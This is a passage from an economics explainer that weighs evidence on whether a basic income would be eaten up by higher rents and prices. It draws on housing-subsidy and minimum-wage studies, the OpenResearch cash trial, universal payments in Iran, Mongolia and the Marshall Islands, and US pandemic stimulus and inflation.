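Estimates for France are near the top of the range. Fack used a reform of French housing benefit in *Are housing benefit an effective way to redistribute income?* and found that each extra euro of benefit raised new claimants' rent by 78 cents. She attributes this to a housing supply that responds very little to rents. The IPP, a French research institute, adds that landlords can easily identify some recipients, especially students, and that most landlords receive their tenants' benefit directly.

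In the United States, poor families can receive housing vouchers, which cover part of the rent on a private home. Susin (2002) compared rent trends in cities where the number of vouchers had grown by different amounts, and estimated that vouchers had raised rents for poor tenants without them by 16%. He calculated that these tenants paid $8.2 billion more in rent while voucher holders received only $5.8 billion, so poor tenants as a group lost money. But Brewer, Browne and colleagues (2019), in *The curious incidence of rent subsidies*, report the criticism that rents in those cities may have been diverging for other reasons. They also describe a later study by Eriksen and Ross, who found that extra vouchers left average rents unchanged. The cheapest homes became cheaper and slightly better ones became more expensive, because voucher holders moved to better homes.

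Results differ widely even within one programme, Britain's Housing Benefit. Gibbons and Manning (2006) studied a cut in the mid-1990s that applied only to new claimants with high rents for their area and household size. They compared those claimants with existing ones and estimated that landlords bore 60% to two-thirds of the cut through lower rents.

Brewer and colleagues studied a broader cut in 2011 and 2012 that affected about a million households. The date on which each household lost money depended on the month its claim had begun, so for a while some households had taken the cut and otherwise similar ones hadn't. Tenants bore about 90% of it. New claimants, many of whom were signing new leases and could have negotiated, bore about 95%. The results for some groups were very different, as these figures from eleven months after the full cut show:

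| Group | Benefit lost per week | Fall in rent per week | Landlords' share of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All existing recipients | £6.84 | £0.79 | 11% |
| Single people aged 25 to 34 | £13.05 | £4.80 | Just over a third |
| Large families who had qualified for five bedrooms | £29.21 | £11.69 | 40% |
| Tenants in expensive parts of London | £41.93 | £5.68 | 14% |

Before the cut, the benefit had paid for single people in their late twenties to live alone and for large families to rent some of the biggest homes in their area. These tenants could manage with less space. The share of the single people living in shared homes rose by 17 percentage points, and landlords who wanted to keep such tenants had to lower the rent. But a parent already living in a small flat has nowhere smaller to go and has to pay the difference. Gibbons and Manning's high-rent claimants were more like the single people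 and large families, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results.

When a subsidy rises, landlords gain most if tenants use the money to compete for more or better housing, and least if they stay where they are and spend it on something else. Brewer and colleagues cite a grant for students living in central Jerusalem. The students had plenty of choice about where to live, and landlords captured four-fifths of the grant.

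In Finland, a 2015 reform greatly increased the housing allowance for some homes but not others. According to VATT, a government research institute, it replaced a limit on floor area with a limit on total rent. *The Incidence of Rent Subsidies* (2024), by Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues, some of whom worked at VATT, found little or no effect on the rents of homes that qualified for more, relative to the rest, because recipients hardly changed where they lived. It concludes that subsidies can help tenants even where building is difficult. This comparison can't detect a rent rise that affects all homes, so the finding is weaker evidence about a payment that every tenant receives. An earlier Finnish study by Viren estimated landlords' share of the allowance at a third to a half.

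### Money for rent and money for anything

Rent subsidies can also give a tenant less reason to resist a rent increase. An American voucher holder usually pays 30% of her income, and the government pays the rest of the rent up to a limit. If her landlord raises the rent by $50 a month and it is still below the limit, she pays nothing extra.

Collinson and Ganong (2018), in *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?*, measured how landlords responded when the voucher limit changed. The government bases the limit on estimates of local rents, which had become less accurate over the years until new census data corrected them in 2005. The correction raised the estimate for a two-bedroom home by 22% in Rhode Island and cut it by 11% in Greater Boston. Because much of the change only fixed old errors, it was a fair test of the limit's effect.

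For each dollar added to the voucher limit, rents rose by 46 cents over six years, while the quality of the homes and neighborhoods rose by about 5 cents. Nearly nine-tenths of the extra public money therefore paid for no improvement that Collinson and Ganong could measure. They found almost the same increase, 47 cents, after a separate change in 2001 in 39 metropolitan areas, where tenants had answered 26 questions about problems such as mold, cockroaches and broken heating. At addresses that voucher holders occupied throughout, rents rose by only 15 cents, perhaps because officials could check the new rent against the old one.

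When Dallas replaced its single limit on housing voucher rents with one for each ZIP code, landlords charged more in expensive areas and less in cheap ones. Tenants also moved to better neighborhoods, at no extra cost to the government.

A tenant with a UBI would pay the whole $50 herself, so she would have a reason to refuse it or look elsewhere. Britain's system worked partly this way. A tenant whose rent was above the British limit paid every further increase herself, and until 2011 a tenant whose rent was below the limit could keep up to £15 a week of the difference. When the government ended this, tenants lost about £5 a week on average, but rents fell by only about £0.80. Brewer and colleagues think even that small fall came from people anticipating the larger cuts that followed.

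A UBI might still help landlords, because they would all know that every applicant had an extra $1,000 a month. Four-fifths of British recipients received their benefit directly, so many landlords may not have known the amount. Knowing about the extra money would help little in a town with empty flats, where a landlord who asks for more loses the tenant to another landlord, but it would help more in a city where twenty people apply for each flat.

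### Minimum wages and rents

Minimum wage increases are closer to a UBI than vouchers are, because low-paid tenants can spend the extra money on anything. In *From Workplace to Residence*, Borg, Gentile Passaro and Hermo (2022) used commuting data to calculate the average minimum wage where each ZIP code's residents worked. They then compared rents in ZIP codes that had the same local minimum wage but whose residents worked under different ones.

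Borg and colleagues found that a 10% rise in the minimum wage at people's workplaces raised rents where they lived by 0.69%. The effect was larger in ZIP codes with more minimum-wage workers and smaller in richer ones. In their simulations, landlords would collect 9.3 cents of each extra dollar workers earned if the federal minimum wage rose from $7.25 to $9, and 11.2 cents if Chicago's rose from $13 to $14. The simulations assume that people don't change where they work, and Borg and colleagues treat them as an approximation for small increases.

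A worker who gets the full 10% raise and spends 35% of her pay on rent loses about 2% of the raise to a 0.69% rent increase. Landlords collect about 10 cents per dollar of raises because everyone in the neighborhood pays the higher rent, including tenants whose wages didn't change. Other shoppers paid part of the cost of higher food benefits in the same way. If every tenant received the extra money, the average tenant would lose about 10 cents of each extra dollar to higher rent.

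An estimate from Japan looks much larger. Atsushi Yamagishi found that a 10% rise in the minimum wage increased rents for low-quality housing by 2.5% to 4.5% (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Minimum wages and rents*, 2023). For a worker who gets the full raise and spends 35% of her pay on rent, the higher rent would use up 9% to 16% of the raise. Yamagishi concludes that workers still benefit. Part of the rent increase may come from people wanting to move to places with higher minimum wages, and a national UBI would not give them that reason to move.

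More recent evidence points to a smaller effect. In a Federal Reserve research note, *Do Landlords Respond to Wage Policy?*, Bowdle (2025) tracked asking rents in 4,666 American apartment buildings and compared buildings in the same metropolitan area that were subject to different minimum wages. After a 10% increase in the minimum wage, rents rose by 0.31% within two months, or 0.53% in cheaper buildings, and then the effect faded until it was undetectable. Landlords may have brought forward increases they were going to make anyway. But Bowdle also suggests that landlords in nearby areas may have raised their own rents a few months later, which would make a lasting increase look temporary.

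All of these wage rises are small compared with a UBI. A payment of $12,000 a year would add 50% to the income of someone earning $24,000, and nobody has measured how rents change when most of a city's poorer tenants receive that much.

### What recipients of $1,000 a month spent on rent

The best evidence on how much of a UBI people would spend on housing comes from the *Unconditional Cash Study* by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped fund. From 2020 to 2023, the study gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Illinois and Texas, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. The $1,000 payments raised recipients' incomes by about 40%, from an average of just under $29,000, according to CBS News.

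Recipients spent an average of $52 a month more on rent than the control group, according to OpenResearch's *Housing Access and Retention*. That is about 5 cents of each extra dollar they received. Their total spending rose by at least $310 a month, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs, so rent made up about a sixth of the increase.

The trial was too small to affect rents itself, but the extra spending can be used to make a rough estimate of how much rents would rise if all tenants spent more. Someone who spends 35% of $29,000 on rent pays about $850 a month, so an extra $52 a month is an increase of about 6%. If every tenant wanted 6% more housing, the formula from the start of this section would give a 12% rise in rents with no new homes and a 3% rise once builders had responded. A 12% rise would cost this tenant about $100 a month, or 10% of the payment, and a 3% rise would cost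 about $25.

The 10% is close to Borg and colleagues' result, but both could be too low for a permanent UBI. People who know the money will stop after three years may not commit to a more expensive home. Some participants owned homes or paid no rent, so $52 could also be a larger percentage of the others' rent.

### A renter with an extra $12,000 a year

Suppose a bus driver earns $40,000 a year and pays $14,000 of it, or 35%, in rent. She then receives a basic income of $12,000 a year and spends the same share, $4,200, on housing. This is far more than the OpenResearch participants spent, so the example favours the sceptics' case. Part of the $4,200 may pay for better housing, and the rest may go to higher rent for the same quality of housing.

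| Landlords' share of the $4,200 | Rise in her rent | Cost per year | Absorbed share of the $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | $420 | 3.5% |
| 50% | 15% | $2,100 | 17.5% |
| 100% | 30% | $4,200 | 35% |

Even if landlords took all of it, she would keep 65% of the payment, before counting any rise in other prices. Her rent would have to rise 86%, from $14,000 to $26,000, to cancel the payment.

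The percentage increase in rent would be larger for poorer tenants. A cook who earns $20,000 and pays $10,000 in rent would face a 42% increase if his landlord charged him $4,200 more, although that would still be 35% of his basic income. A homeowner in either job would not face a rent increase, and might gain if the home's value went up.

The government could tax land to recover some of what landlords gained. In a competitive market, sellers can't pass on a tax when supply is completely fixed, because they already charge as much as buyers will pay. A tax on buildings, by contrast, would discourage construction. Thomas Spence's plan drew its payments from land rents, so higher rents would have funded part of the next payment.

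### Moving to a cheaper place

UBI supporters can reply that a tenant who faces a higher rent could move somewhere cheaper, because a UBI, unlike most jobs, moves with the recipient. There is some evidence that people would use it this way. OpenResearch reports that recipients in the trial were more likely than the control group to move to another home and to another neighborhood.

When tenants move to a cheaper town, rents there rise because the newcomers add to demand from existing residents, who also have more money from the payment. The move can still lower the average rent increase across both places if the town can build more homes. Suppose that a city with no room to build and a town of the same size with a supply elasticity of 3 both see demand for housing rise 6%. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, rents rise 12% in the city and 1.7% in the town, an average of 6.9%. If 2% of the city's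 tenants then move to the town, the increases become about 8% and 2.3%, and the average falls to 5.1%.

A UBI could also increase the number of households looking for a home. Recipients in the trial were 4.2 percentage points more likely than the control group to pay for housing, and some of them had probably been living with relatives for free. The British cut had the opposite effect, pushing single people into shared flats. If a UBI let millions of adults move out of their parents' homes, rents would rise most in cities that were already short of small flats. For many of those adults, though, having their own place would be one of the main benefits.

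Workers who lose their jobs to AI have less reason to stay in an expensive city, but they may find it hard to rent anywhere else. OpenResearch interviewed participants who couldn't move because landlords wanted a good credit score and an income of three times the rent. Under that rule, someone whose only income was a UBI of $1,000 a month could rent a home for at most $333. Landlords might relax the rule for a payment that continues after a layoff, and one participant listed her monthly transfers as income when she applied for a home.

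## Countries that paid nearly everyone: Iran, Mongolia and the Marshall Islands

The estimates for rents and grocery prices come from cases where extra money reached only some people or places. A UBI would reach every tenant and shopper at once, and three governments have tried something close to that. In December 2010, Iran began making monthly payments to nearly all its residents. Mongolia shared out mining money between 2010 and 2012, and the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state of about 43,000 people, has paid its citizens every quarter since November 2025. Prices rose quickly in all three countries, but because each government paid almost everyone, there is no obvious comparison group to show how much of the rise the payments caused.

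### Cash in place of cheap fuel in Iran

Iran's payment began as compensation for higher prices. The government had long sold fuel far below its price abroad, with gasoline at about 10 cents a litre and diesel at 1.6 cents. Official estimates put the cost of all its price subsidies above $100 billion a year, and 70% of that went to 30% of the population, mostly better-off people in cities. According to Karshenas and Tabatabai's *Universal Basic Income by Default* (2019), the government planned to raise prices and return part of the proceeds to poorer households in cash. It collected data on family incomes to decide who qualified, but so many people objected to their classification that it paid everybody instead.

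On December 19, 2010, Iran's government raised the prices of fuel, electricity, water, bread and other goods by 75% to 2,000%. At the same time, it began paying 455,000 rials (about $45) a person each month into the bank account of the head of each household. For a family of four on the median income, this came to 28% of household income.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put the cost of Iran's programme at 6.1% of GDP in the first year, according to Karshenas and Tabatabai. *Fiscal policy, inequality, and poverty in Iran* (Enami, Lustig and Taqdiri, 2019) lists it at only 2.95% of GDP in a table of the government budget. The higher figure is probably right, because paying 455,000 rials a month to 70 million people would cost 6.1% of the GDP given in the same table. At that cost, Iran's programme was more than half as large, relative to the economy, as a UBI of $1,000 a month would be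 in the United States.

### How Iranian prices moved

Monthly inflation rose during the first six months, as households began paying more for energy, utilities and bread, and then fell quickly in the second half of the year. It rose again in the second year and passed 40% in 2012/13. The table uses yearly averages of Karshenas and Tabatabai's index of city prices, which smooth out that peak.

| Year | Price rise on the year before | What the payment bought (2010 = 100) |
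|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 21% | 82 |
| 2012 | 31% | 63 |
| 2013 | 35% | 47 |
| 2014 | 15% | 40 |
| 2015 | 12% | 36 |
| 2016 | 9% | 33 |
| 2017 | 10% | 30 |

Ending the subsidies would have raised prices even if nobody had received any cash. Enami and colleagues put this effect at about 21%. That is probably too high, because it equals the whole rise in the price index between 2010 and 2011, and Iran would have had some inflation anyway. The direct effect on households was much smaller. Research that Karshenas and Tabatabai cite found that the higher prices of subsidised goods added about 5% to the spending of the poorest tenth of households and at most 2.4% to that of the richest. But businesses also paid more for energy, and many of them passed the cost on.

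New money was another source of inflation. Parliament had intended the programme to pay for itself, and the law allowed households no more than half of the extra revenue, or about $17 a person each month, but the government paid $45. In the first year, the office that ran the payments borrowed a quarter of its budget, about 1.6% of GDP, from the central bank. Enami and colleagues cite an Iranian news agency report that over the first 18 months the payments cost almost twice what the higher energy prices brought in. Some of the extra revenue went to state utility companies instead of the payments office, so the office's deficit may overstate how much new money the whole reform required.

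International sanctions tightened toward the end of the first year of payments. Economic activity dropped, and the rial lost much of its value, which made imports more expensive. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, and the rial collapsed again. A dollar cost about 10,000 rials when the payments began and more than 100,000 on the unofficial market by the end of 2018.

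### Whether the payments caused the inflation

Iran's payments started on the same day as the energy price rises, so the jump in prices over the next six months could have come from either. A steady payment that adds to demand would raise prices once, much as a one-time increase in energy prices would. The inflation of 2012 and 2013 is harder to attribute to demand from the payments, because by 2013 each payment bought less than half what it had at the start, yet prices were rising faster than in 2011.

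The central bank's lending could have had a more lasting effect on prices. Suppose output was fixed and the bank created new money worth 1.6% of the first year's GDP every year to fund the payments. If people spent each new rial once a year, as in the example with five people, prices would have been about 11% higher after seven years. They actually rose 231%. But money changes hands more often than that, and if each new rial led to five rials of spending a year, prices would have risen 56%. If the central bank also had to cover half of the programme's cost instead of a quarter, they would have risen about 107%. New money for the payments could therefore explain between a twentieth and almost half of the actual rise, and the top of that range requires the shortfall to have continued every year.

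Karshenas and Tabatabai doubt that the payments raised prices much. They argue that Iranian households and firms tended to save more than the government, so moving money to them should have reduced total spending. As evidence, they report that household consumption fell from 46.4% of the country's total spending in 2009/10 to 45.6% in 2010/11, which they call the programme's first full year. But the Iranian year 2010/11 ended in March 2011, only three months after the payments began, so the fall is weak evidence of their effect.

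There is also little sign that the payments raised prices by discouraging work. A 2017 study by Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, discussed by Karshenas and Tabatabai, compared workers who received the payments in the early months with workers who didn't. It found no reduction in work among the poorest 40%. People in their twenties worked less, possibly because more of them went to university.

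The payments probably added modestly to Iran's inflation, through the central bank, but inflation had a much larger effect on what the payments could buy. Sceptics are right that higher prices wiped out most of the value of a nearly universal payment. But the government could have raised the payment with prices and chose not to. Removing people from the programme had proved politically dangerous. When parliament voted in 2016 to exclude about 24 million people, the government removed only 5 million and had to restore 1.5 million after complaints. Karshenas and Tabatabai think it decided to let inflation shrink the programme instead.

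### Who came out ahead in the first year

We don't know how much of the price rise the reform caused, but we can calculate who would have gained if it had caused all of it. A household gains if prices rise by a smaller percentage than the payment adds to its other income. With a 21% price rise, the payment has to make up at least 17.4% of the household's spending. Karshenas and Tabatabai estimated this share for each tenth of the population in 2011. The absorbed shares below assume that households spent all their income and that their other income didn't rise.

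| Household | Payment as a share of spending | Absorbed share |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, poorest tenth | 80% | 22% |
| Rural, average | 26% | 66% |
| City, poorest tenth | 42% | 41% |
| City, just above the middle | 18% | 97% |
| City, average | 14% | 122% |
| City, richest tenth | 5% | 354% |

On these assumptions, the poorest 60% of city households gained, as did all but the richest tenth of rural households. The losses are overestimates, because many people's wages and profits rose with prices and some of the 21% rise would have happened anyway. They also include the cost of higher energy prices, which worked like a sales tax on fuel and paid for most of the programme.

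### How much value the payment lost

Karshenas and Tabatabai calculate that the payment had lost about 70% of its buying power by 2017. Enami and Lustig (2018), in *Inflation and the Erosion of the Poverty Reduction Impact*, write that its real value was "cut nearly in half" in five years. The estimates differ mostly because they cover different periods. Enami and Lustig count from 2011/12, after the first jump in prices, and stop in 2015/16. Karshenas and Tabatabai's index shows a 56% loss between 2011 and 2015. Enami and Lustig report that prices rose 136.5% over their period, which implies a 58% loss, so "nearly in half" understates it.

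Karshenas and Tabatabai also say that the payment had lost some 90% of its real value by the end of 2018. That figure comes from comparing its dollar value at the unofficial exchange rate, less than $5, with the original $45. The payment lost less of its buying power within Iran, because the rial had fallen further against the dollar than against local goods and services. Mokhtari and Ghoddusi (2024), in *Inequality and Energy Subsidies Reform*, adjust for local prices and find that the payment fell from about $3 a day in 2010 to 73 cents in 2019, a loss of 76%.

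Even after losing more than half its value, the payment kept many people out of poverty. The Economic Research Forum's *Poverty reduction efforts in Iran* reports that the payment reduced the poverty rate by 11.3 percentage points in 2011/12 and by 6.4 points in 2015/16. In rural areas, the reduction shrank from 21.9 points to 11.0 over the same period. If higher prices had fully cancelled out the payment, it would not have reduced poverty.

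The government has since added payments several times as prices rose. In November 2019 it raised fuel prices again and introduced an extra payment, first for 60 million people and then, after protests, for 75 million. In 2022 it ended a subsidised exchange rate for many food imports and paid 3 million or 4 million rials a month to everyone outside the richest tenth. In January 2026, during protests over the cost of living, it announced a monthly credit of 10 million rials for buying basic goods. This was 22 times the original payment in rials, but it was worth about $7 at the market exchange rate.

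### Mongolia's mining money

Before the 2008 election, both of Mongolia's main parties promised voters cash from the country's mines. Parliament then created a Human Development Fund, which paid every citizen from 2010. In 2011 each citizen received 21,000 tugrik a month, about $17, and the payments totalled roughly 5% of GDP over the year. The mines were not yet earning enough to cover this, so the government relied partly on advance payments from the foreign investors in the Oyu Tolgoi copper mine and from a Chinese company buying coal from the Tavan Tolgoi mine.

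Inflation in Mongolia averaged about 10% in 2010 and 2011, then about 15% in 2012. Mongolia was a likely place for a universal payment to raise prices, because the economy had little slack. Mine construction helped output grow by about 17% in 2011, and the government was also spending more on wages and building. But other things also pushed up prices. A harsh winter in 2009 and 2010 killed about a fifth of the country's livestock, which made meat more expensive. Inflation had been above 20% in 2008, before the fund existed. It was still above 10% in 2014, two years after the payments stopped, when the central bank was lending heavily.

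Even if the payments had caused the whole 10% rise in prices in 2011, anyone whose other income was less than ten times the payment, or about $170 a month, would still have gained. A person whose other income was twice the payment would have lost 27% of the payment's value to higher prices. The true losses were probably smaller, but nobody can tell by how much from national inflation alone.

Mongolia's payments ended in mid-2012, around the time of that year's election. Mining revenue had fallen short of what politicians had promised, and the government had already spent some of its future earnings. The new government went back to a monthly payment for children, which cost much less. The programme ended for lack of money, and higher prices had not made the payments worthless by then.

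### Dollars in the Marshall Islands

The Marshall Islands uses the US dollar and has no central bank that could create money to fund a basic income. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States set up under the Compact of Free Association, a treaty that gives the US military access to the islands. Like Alaska's dividend, the payment therefore adds to local spending without a tax on residents to offset it. Johnson reported in *Marshall Islands abuzz over ‘UBI’* that the first payment, of $201.92, went out on November 26, 2025. The islanders call the programme Enra, after a woven food basket.

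The amount per person has changed because the fund releases a limited sum and more people signed up after the first payment. In May 2026 the government used World Bank money to bring the payment back to $200, according to Johnson (2026). *Beyond Cash*, a blog post by Nematova and Ryu for the United Nations Development Programme, gives the August figures.

| Payment | Recipients | Each person received | Total |
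|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 33,119 | $201.92 | $6.7 million |
| March 2026 | 40,610 | $163 | $6.6 million |
| May 2026 | about 41,000 | $200 | $8.2 million |
| August 2026 | 40,714 | $215.85 | $8.8 million |

The government had budgeted $27 million for the year, which is 8.1% of GDP according to the IMF's *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), or 7.8% using the World Bank's (2026) slightly larger GDP figure of about $348 million. The four payments add up to about $30 million, or roughly 9% of GDP. Relative to the economy, the programme is nearly as large as a UBI of $1,000 a month would be in the United States, but each person receives only about $800 a year, or 6% of the average wage in a formal job.

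The islands produce little themselves, so the IMF expected imports to meet most of the extra demand, which would mainly widen the trade deficit. It saw more risk of higher prices for housing, restaurant meals and transport. It also warned that paying everyone on the same day each quarter could cause short-lived shortages, and advised the government to coordinate with importers and monitor prices. Its main objection was to the cost, and it urged the government to replace the UBI as soon as possible with payments to the people who need them most.

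Spending did surge. Johnson describes crowds in every shop and in local restaurants after the earlier payments. But in *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration* (Evans, 2026), a paralegal in the capital, Majuro, says his family saved half of the money. He also recalls that a boiled egg, now a dollar, used to cost 10 cents, but that rise came before the basic income.

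### What pushed up prices on the islands in 2026

Before the programme began, the IMF forecast that average inflation would rise from 5.2% in the 2025 fiscal year to 5.9% in 2026. It expected the basic income and a series of minimum wage increases to keep inflation high. If the payments caused the whole 0.7-point increase, a family of five living on one average formal wage, about $13,300 a year, would lose about 3% of its $4,000 basic income to higher prices.

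By June 2026 the World Bank was projecting inflation of 8.6% in the Marshall Islands, which it linked to disruption in global energy markets. Fuel costs had tripled, adding about $40 million to the country's import bill. That is more than the basic income paid out in its first year, and it took money out of the islands, while the payments brought money in. Electricity prices rose by six cents per kilowatt hour in May, the first of two planned increases, according to Island Times' *Majuro reels from huge power rate increase* (2026). Extra spending by residents did not cause the rise in fuel or electricity prices.

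If the payments caused the whole 8.6% price rise, which is more than the World Bank allowed, the family of five would lose 34% of its payment but still be about $2,600 a year better off. A single worker on the same wage would lose more than the $800 payment and end up about $320 a year worse off. Even in this extreme case, most of the net loss would fall on people with few dependants and higher wages.

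The Marshallese payment could still lose value to inflation, as Iran's did. Officials told the IMF they might cap the scheme so that it would not grow with inflation. Based on IMF forecasts made before the fuel crisis, a payment frozen in 2026 would buy about 12% less by 2030. For now, though, the government has proposed a budget of $32.5 million for the 2027 fiscal year to keep the payment at about $200.

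### Finding a comparison when everyone gets the money

Mokhtari and Ghoddusi used the third-richest tenth of Iran's population as a partial substitute for a comparison group. From data on energy use before the reform, they calculated how much each tenth would gain from the payments and lose from higher energy prices. For the third-richest tenth, the two roughly cancelled out. Sanctions affected these households like everyone else, but the reform should have had little net effect on their finances.

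Relative to that group, the poorest tenth's spending rose by about 30% and the richest tenth's fell by more than 14% in the three years after the reform. The poorest 70% gained overall, which is close to the result of the simple break-even calculation, although the two methods have little in common. Inequality fell when the payments began and rose again as inflation reduced their real value. It hardly changed when the government raised energy prices in 2014 without raising the payments.

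The method measures each group's share of the country's total spending, so it can't detect a loss that cut every group's spending by the same proportion. Mokhtari and Ghoddusi cite a study by Zarepour and Wagner that found the reform reduced average household consumption by 7% to 9%. Both results could be true if poorer people received a larger share of a smaller total. Iran therefore provides fairly strong evidence that the reform moved buying power toward poorer people, but much weaker evidence about its effect on the price level.

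Researchers have better ways to measure price effects in the Marshall Islands. The payments arrive on four known dates a year, so prices in the weeks around them could reveal short-term increases, as they did in studies of American food benefits. Researchers could also check whether prices changed when the amount per person fell by a fifth in March 2026 and rose again in May. To find lasting effects, they could compare the islands with Palau and the Federated States of Micronesia, which also use the dollar, import most of their goods and have similar treaties with the United States, but don't pay a basic income. All three would have faced the same jump in world fuel prices, although they may not depend on fuel equally.

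Nobody appears to have published such a study yet. Nematova and Ryu point out that the number of people paid is a poor measure of what the money does for them, and that living standards could improve for other reasons. Official statistics are also slow to appear. EconMAP's *RMI FY25 Economic Statistics (Preliminary)* (2026), updated in May 2026, includes consumer prices only for fiscal years that ended before the first payment.

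## Pandemic payments and the inflation of 2021 to 2023

During the pandemic, rich countries faced a puzzle like Iran's. In 2020 and 2021 the American government borrowed money and sent several thousand dollars to most households while factories and ports were struggling to keep up with demand. By June 2022 consumer prices were 9% higher than a year earlier. Critics who warn that a UBI would reignite inflation have this episode in mind. As in Iran, several things pushed prices up at once, but economists have far better data on the American case and have studied it much more closely.

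### The payments and what people did with them

The federal government sent households $931 billion in direct payments between April 2020 and December 2021, according to *Stimulus Checks*, a 2022 summary by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.

| Payment | Start | Maximum amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | April 2020 | $1,200 per adult, $500 per child | $280.0 billion |
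| Second check | December 2020 | $600 per person | $147.9 billion |
| Third check | March 2021 | $1,400 per person | $409.6 billion |
| Child tax credit | July 2021, monthly until December | $250 or $300 per child each month | $93.5 billion |

The checks had no work requirement and no minimum income, and they shrank only for single people earning above $75,000 and couples earning above $150,000. They resembled a UBI in those respects, but they were much smaller. An adult could receive $3,200 in about a year, compared with $12,000 from a UBI of $1,000 a month.

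People who lost their jobs got more. The federal government added $600 a week (about $2,600 a month) to their ordinary state benefits for about four months in 2020, and $300 a week for much of 2021.

Researchers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, estimate that the pandemic laws added $5.1 trillion to deficits, with more than half of it enacted before the American Rescue Plan of March 2021. The checks and child credits made up less than a fifth of the total. Much of the rest went to businesses, state governments, hospitals and the unemployed.

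Households spent no more of the checks than of earlier tax rebates, and possibly less, according to Brookings' *Lessons learned from Economic Impact Payments during COVID-19* (2022). People were stuck at home and worried about the future, and many had money from other programmes. The first check was saved by 35% of households earning over $100,000 that had not lost income, but by only 2% of those earning under $25,000 that had, according to their own reports. About two-thirds of the money went to taxpayers earning less than $75,000, according to CRFB's *Breaking Down $800 Billion in Economic Impact Payments*.

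The savings may only have delayed the effect on prices. *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2023) lists the savings people built up during the pandemic among the causes of strong demand afterwards. Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and Olivier Blanchard is a former chief economist of the IMF.

### Estimates of what fiscal support added to prices

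Most other rich countries paid their residents less during the pandemic. Òscar Jordà and Fernanda Nechio of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, with Liu and Rivera-Reyes, compared the United States with nine of these countries in *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (2022). During 2021, inflation excluding food and energy rose from below 2% to above 4% in the United States, and from about 1% to 2.5% on average in the other countries. Using the less generous countries as a comparison group, they measured how inflation responds when incomes after tax and benefits rise above their usual trend. They estimated that if American support had been as modest as in those countries, inflation at the end of 2021 would have been about 3 percentage points lower. The margin of error is wide, and the figure was at the upper end of the estimates available then. They also warned that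 without the support the economy might have slipped into deflation.

In a Federal Reserve study, *Fiscal policy and excess inflation during Covid-19*, de Soyres, Santacreu and Young (2022) examined how government support raised prices, using phone-location data to track each country's lockdowns and reopenings. Where governments had spent more, people bought more goods in both periods, but factories did not produce noticeably more. Inflation also rose further above its 2015 to 2019 average in countries that spent more and in those that traded heavily with big spenders. De Soyres and colleagues estimate that American support added 2.5 percentage points to American inflation and European support added 1.8 points in the euro area. They treat such figures as the higher end of the likely range, because the hardest-hit countries may have both spent the most and rebounded the most.

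American pandemic support also added about 0.5 points to British inflation. Comparing American inflation with inflation in other countries therefore misses part of the effect. Comparisons between neighboring villages have the same problem when people shop in both.

*Do Deficits Cause Inflation?* (Hazell and Hobler, 2025) studies a single event instead of comparing countries. On January 5, 2021, two elections in Georgia decided which party would control the Senate. Investment banks gave the Democrats a 50% chance of winning both, and expected $900 billion of stimulus if they did and none if they didn't. Their victory therefore raised expected deficits by $450 billion, or 2.1% of GDP. Judging by the prices of inflation swaps, which are contracts that pay out according to future consumer prices, traders immediately began to expect the price level to be 0.39% higher over two years, or 0.19% for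 each 1% of GDP in added deficits.

By this measure, the stimulus laws of December 2020 and March 2021, worth 13% of GDP, raised prices by 2.5%. The first pandemic law, the CARES Act of March 2020, would have added another 1.8%. Later oil shocks and shortages can't distort the result, because the forecasts were made before they happened. But the method multiplies the effect of one small surprise by about six, and the riot at the Capitol the day after the vote could also have affected the forecasts. Hazell and Hobler present evidence that the riot didn't matter, and argue that the true effect is probably larger because forecasts tend to underreact to news.

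They describe the 2.5% as about a third of the inflation of 2021 and 2022. But consumer prices rose about 14% over those two years, so the 2.5% was less than a fifth of the total rise. They may have left out inflation that would have happened anyway.

The largest of these estimates is also the only one limited to payments to people, including unemployment benefits. Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Shin (2026), in *Are Fiscal Transfers Inflationary?*, used American data from 1953 to 2019 to separate unusual increases in such payments from the automatic increases that come with any recession. They estimated that the unusual increases after 2019 raised the price level by about 5% by the end of 2021, and that much of that effect lasted through 2024. Disrupted supply chains raised prices by more. Without the payments, output per person would have fallen by over 20%, as in the Great Depression.

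Arias and colleagues had to extrapolate far beyond typical changes in payments to get these figures, since some of the pandemic payments were up to 50 times as large. The 5% also covers only the unusual part of the unexpected surge in payments, which was about half of it in the two peak quarters.

### Why the estimates disagree

Bernanke and Blanchard seem to reach a different conclusion. Their model explains inflation by energy prices, food prices, shortages and the number of job openings per unemployed person. They measured shortages by how often Americans searched Google for "shortage". Shortages mattered most in the spring of 2021, and energy prices explain much of the rise in inflation from late 2021 to mid-2022. The tight labor market contributed little at first, but its contribution had grown by early 2023. *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (Bernanke and Blanchard 2025),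 the published version, reaches the same conclusion.

The model has no variable for government support, so this result doesn't show that the checks were harmless, though it is sometimes cited as if it did. If a family spends its checks on a car while chips are scarce, the resulting price rise counts as a shortage. If it takes a road trip and the oil price goes up, that counts as an energy price increase. Bernanke and Blanchard conclude that the inflation "largely reflected strong aggregate demand", which easy fiscal and monetary policy had helped to create. They measured where the pressure on prices appeared, while the other studies tried to measure how much of it came from government money.

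In *What Caused U.S. Postpandemic Inflation?*, Lorenzoni (2025) added fiscal policy to an earlier model and found that it contributed a total of 2.4 percentage points of inflation between early 2020 and early 2025. He also found that most of the original model's estimated effects on inflation were not statistically different from zero, so any breakdown of inflation's causes based on that model is imprecise.

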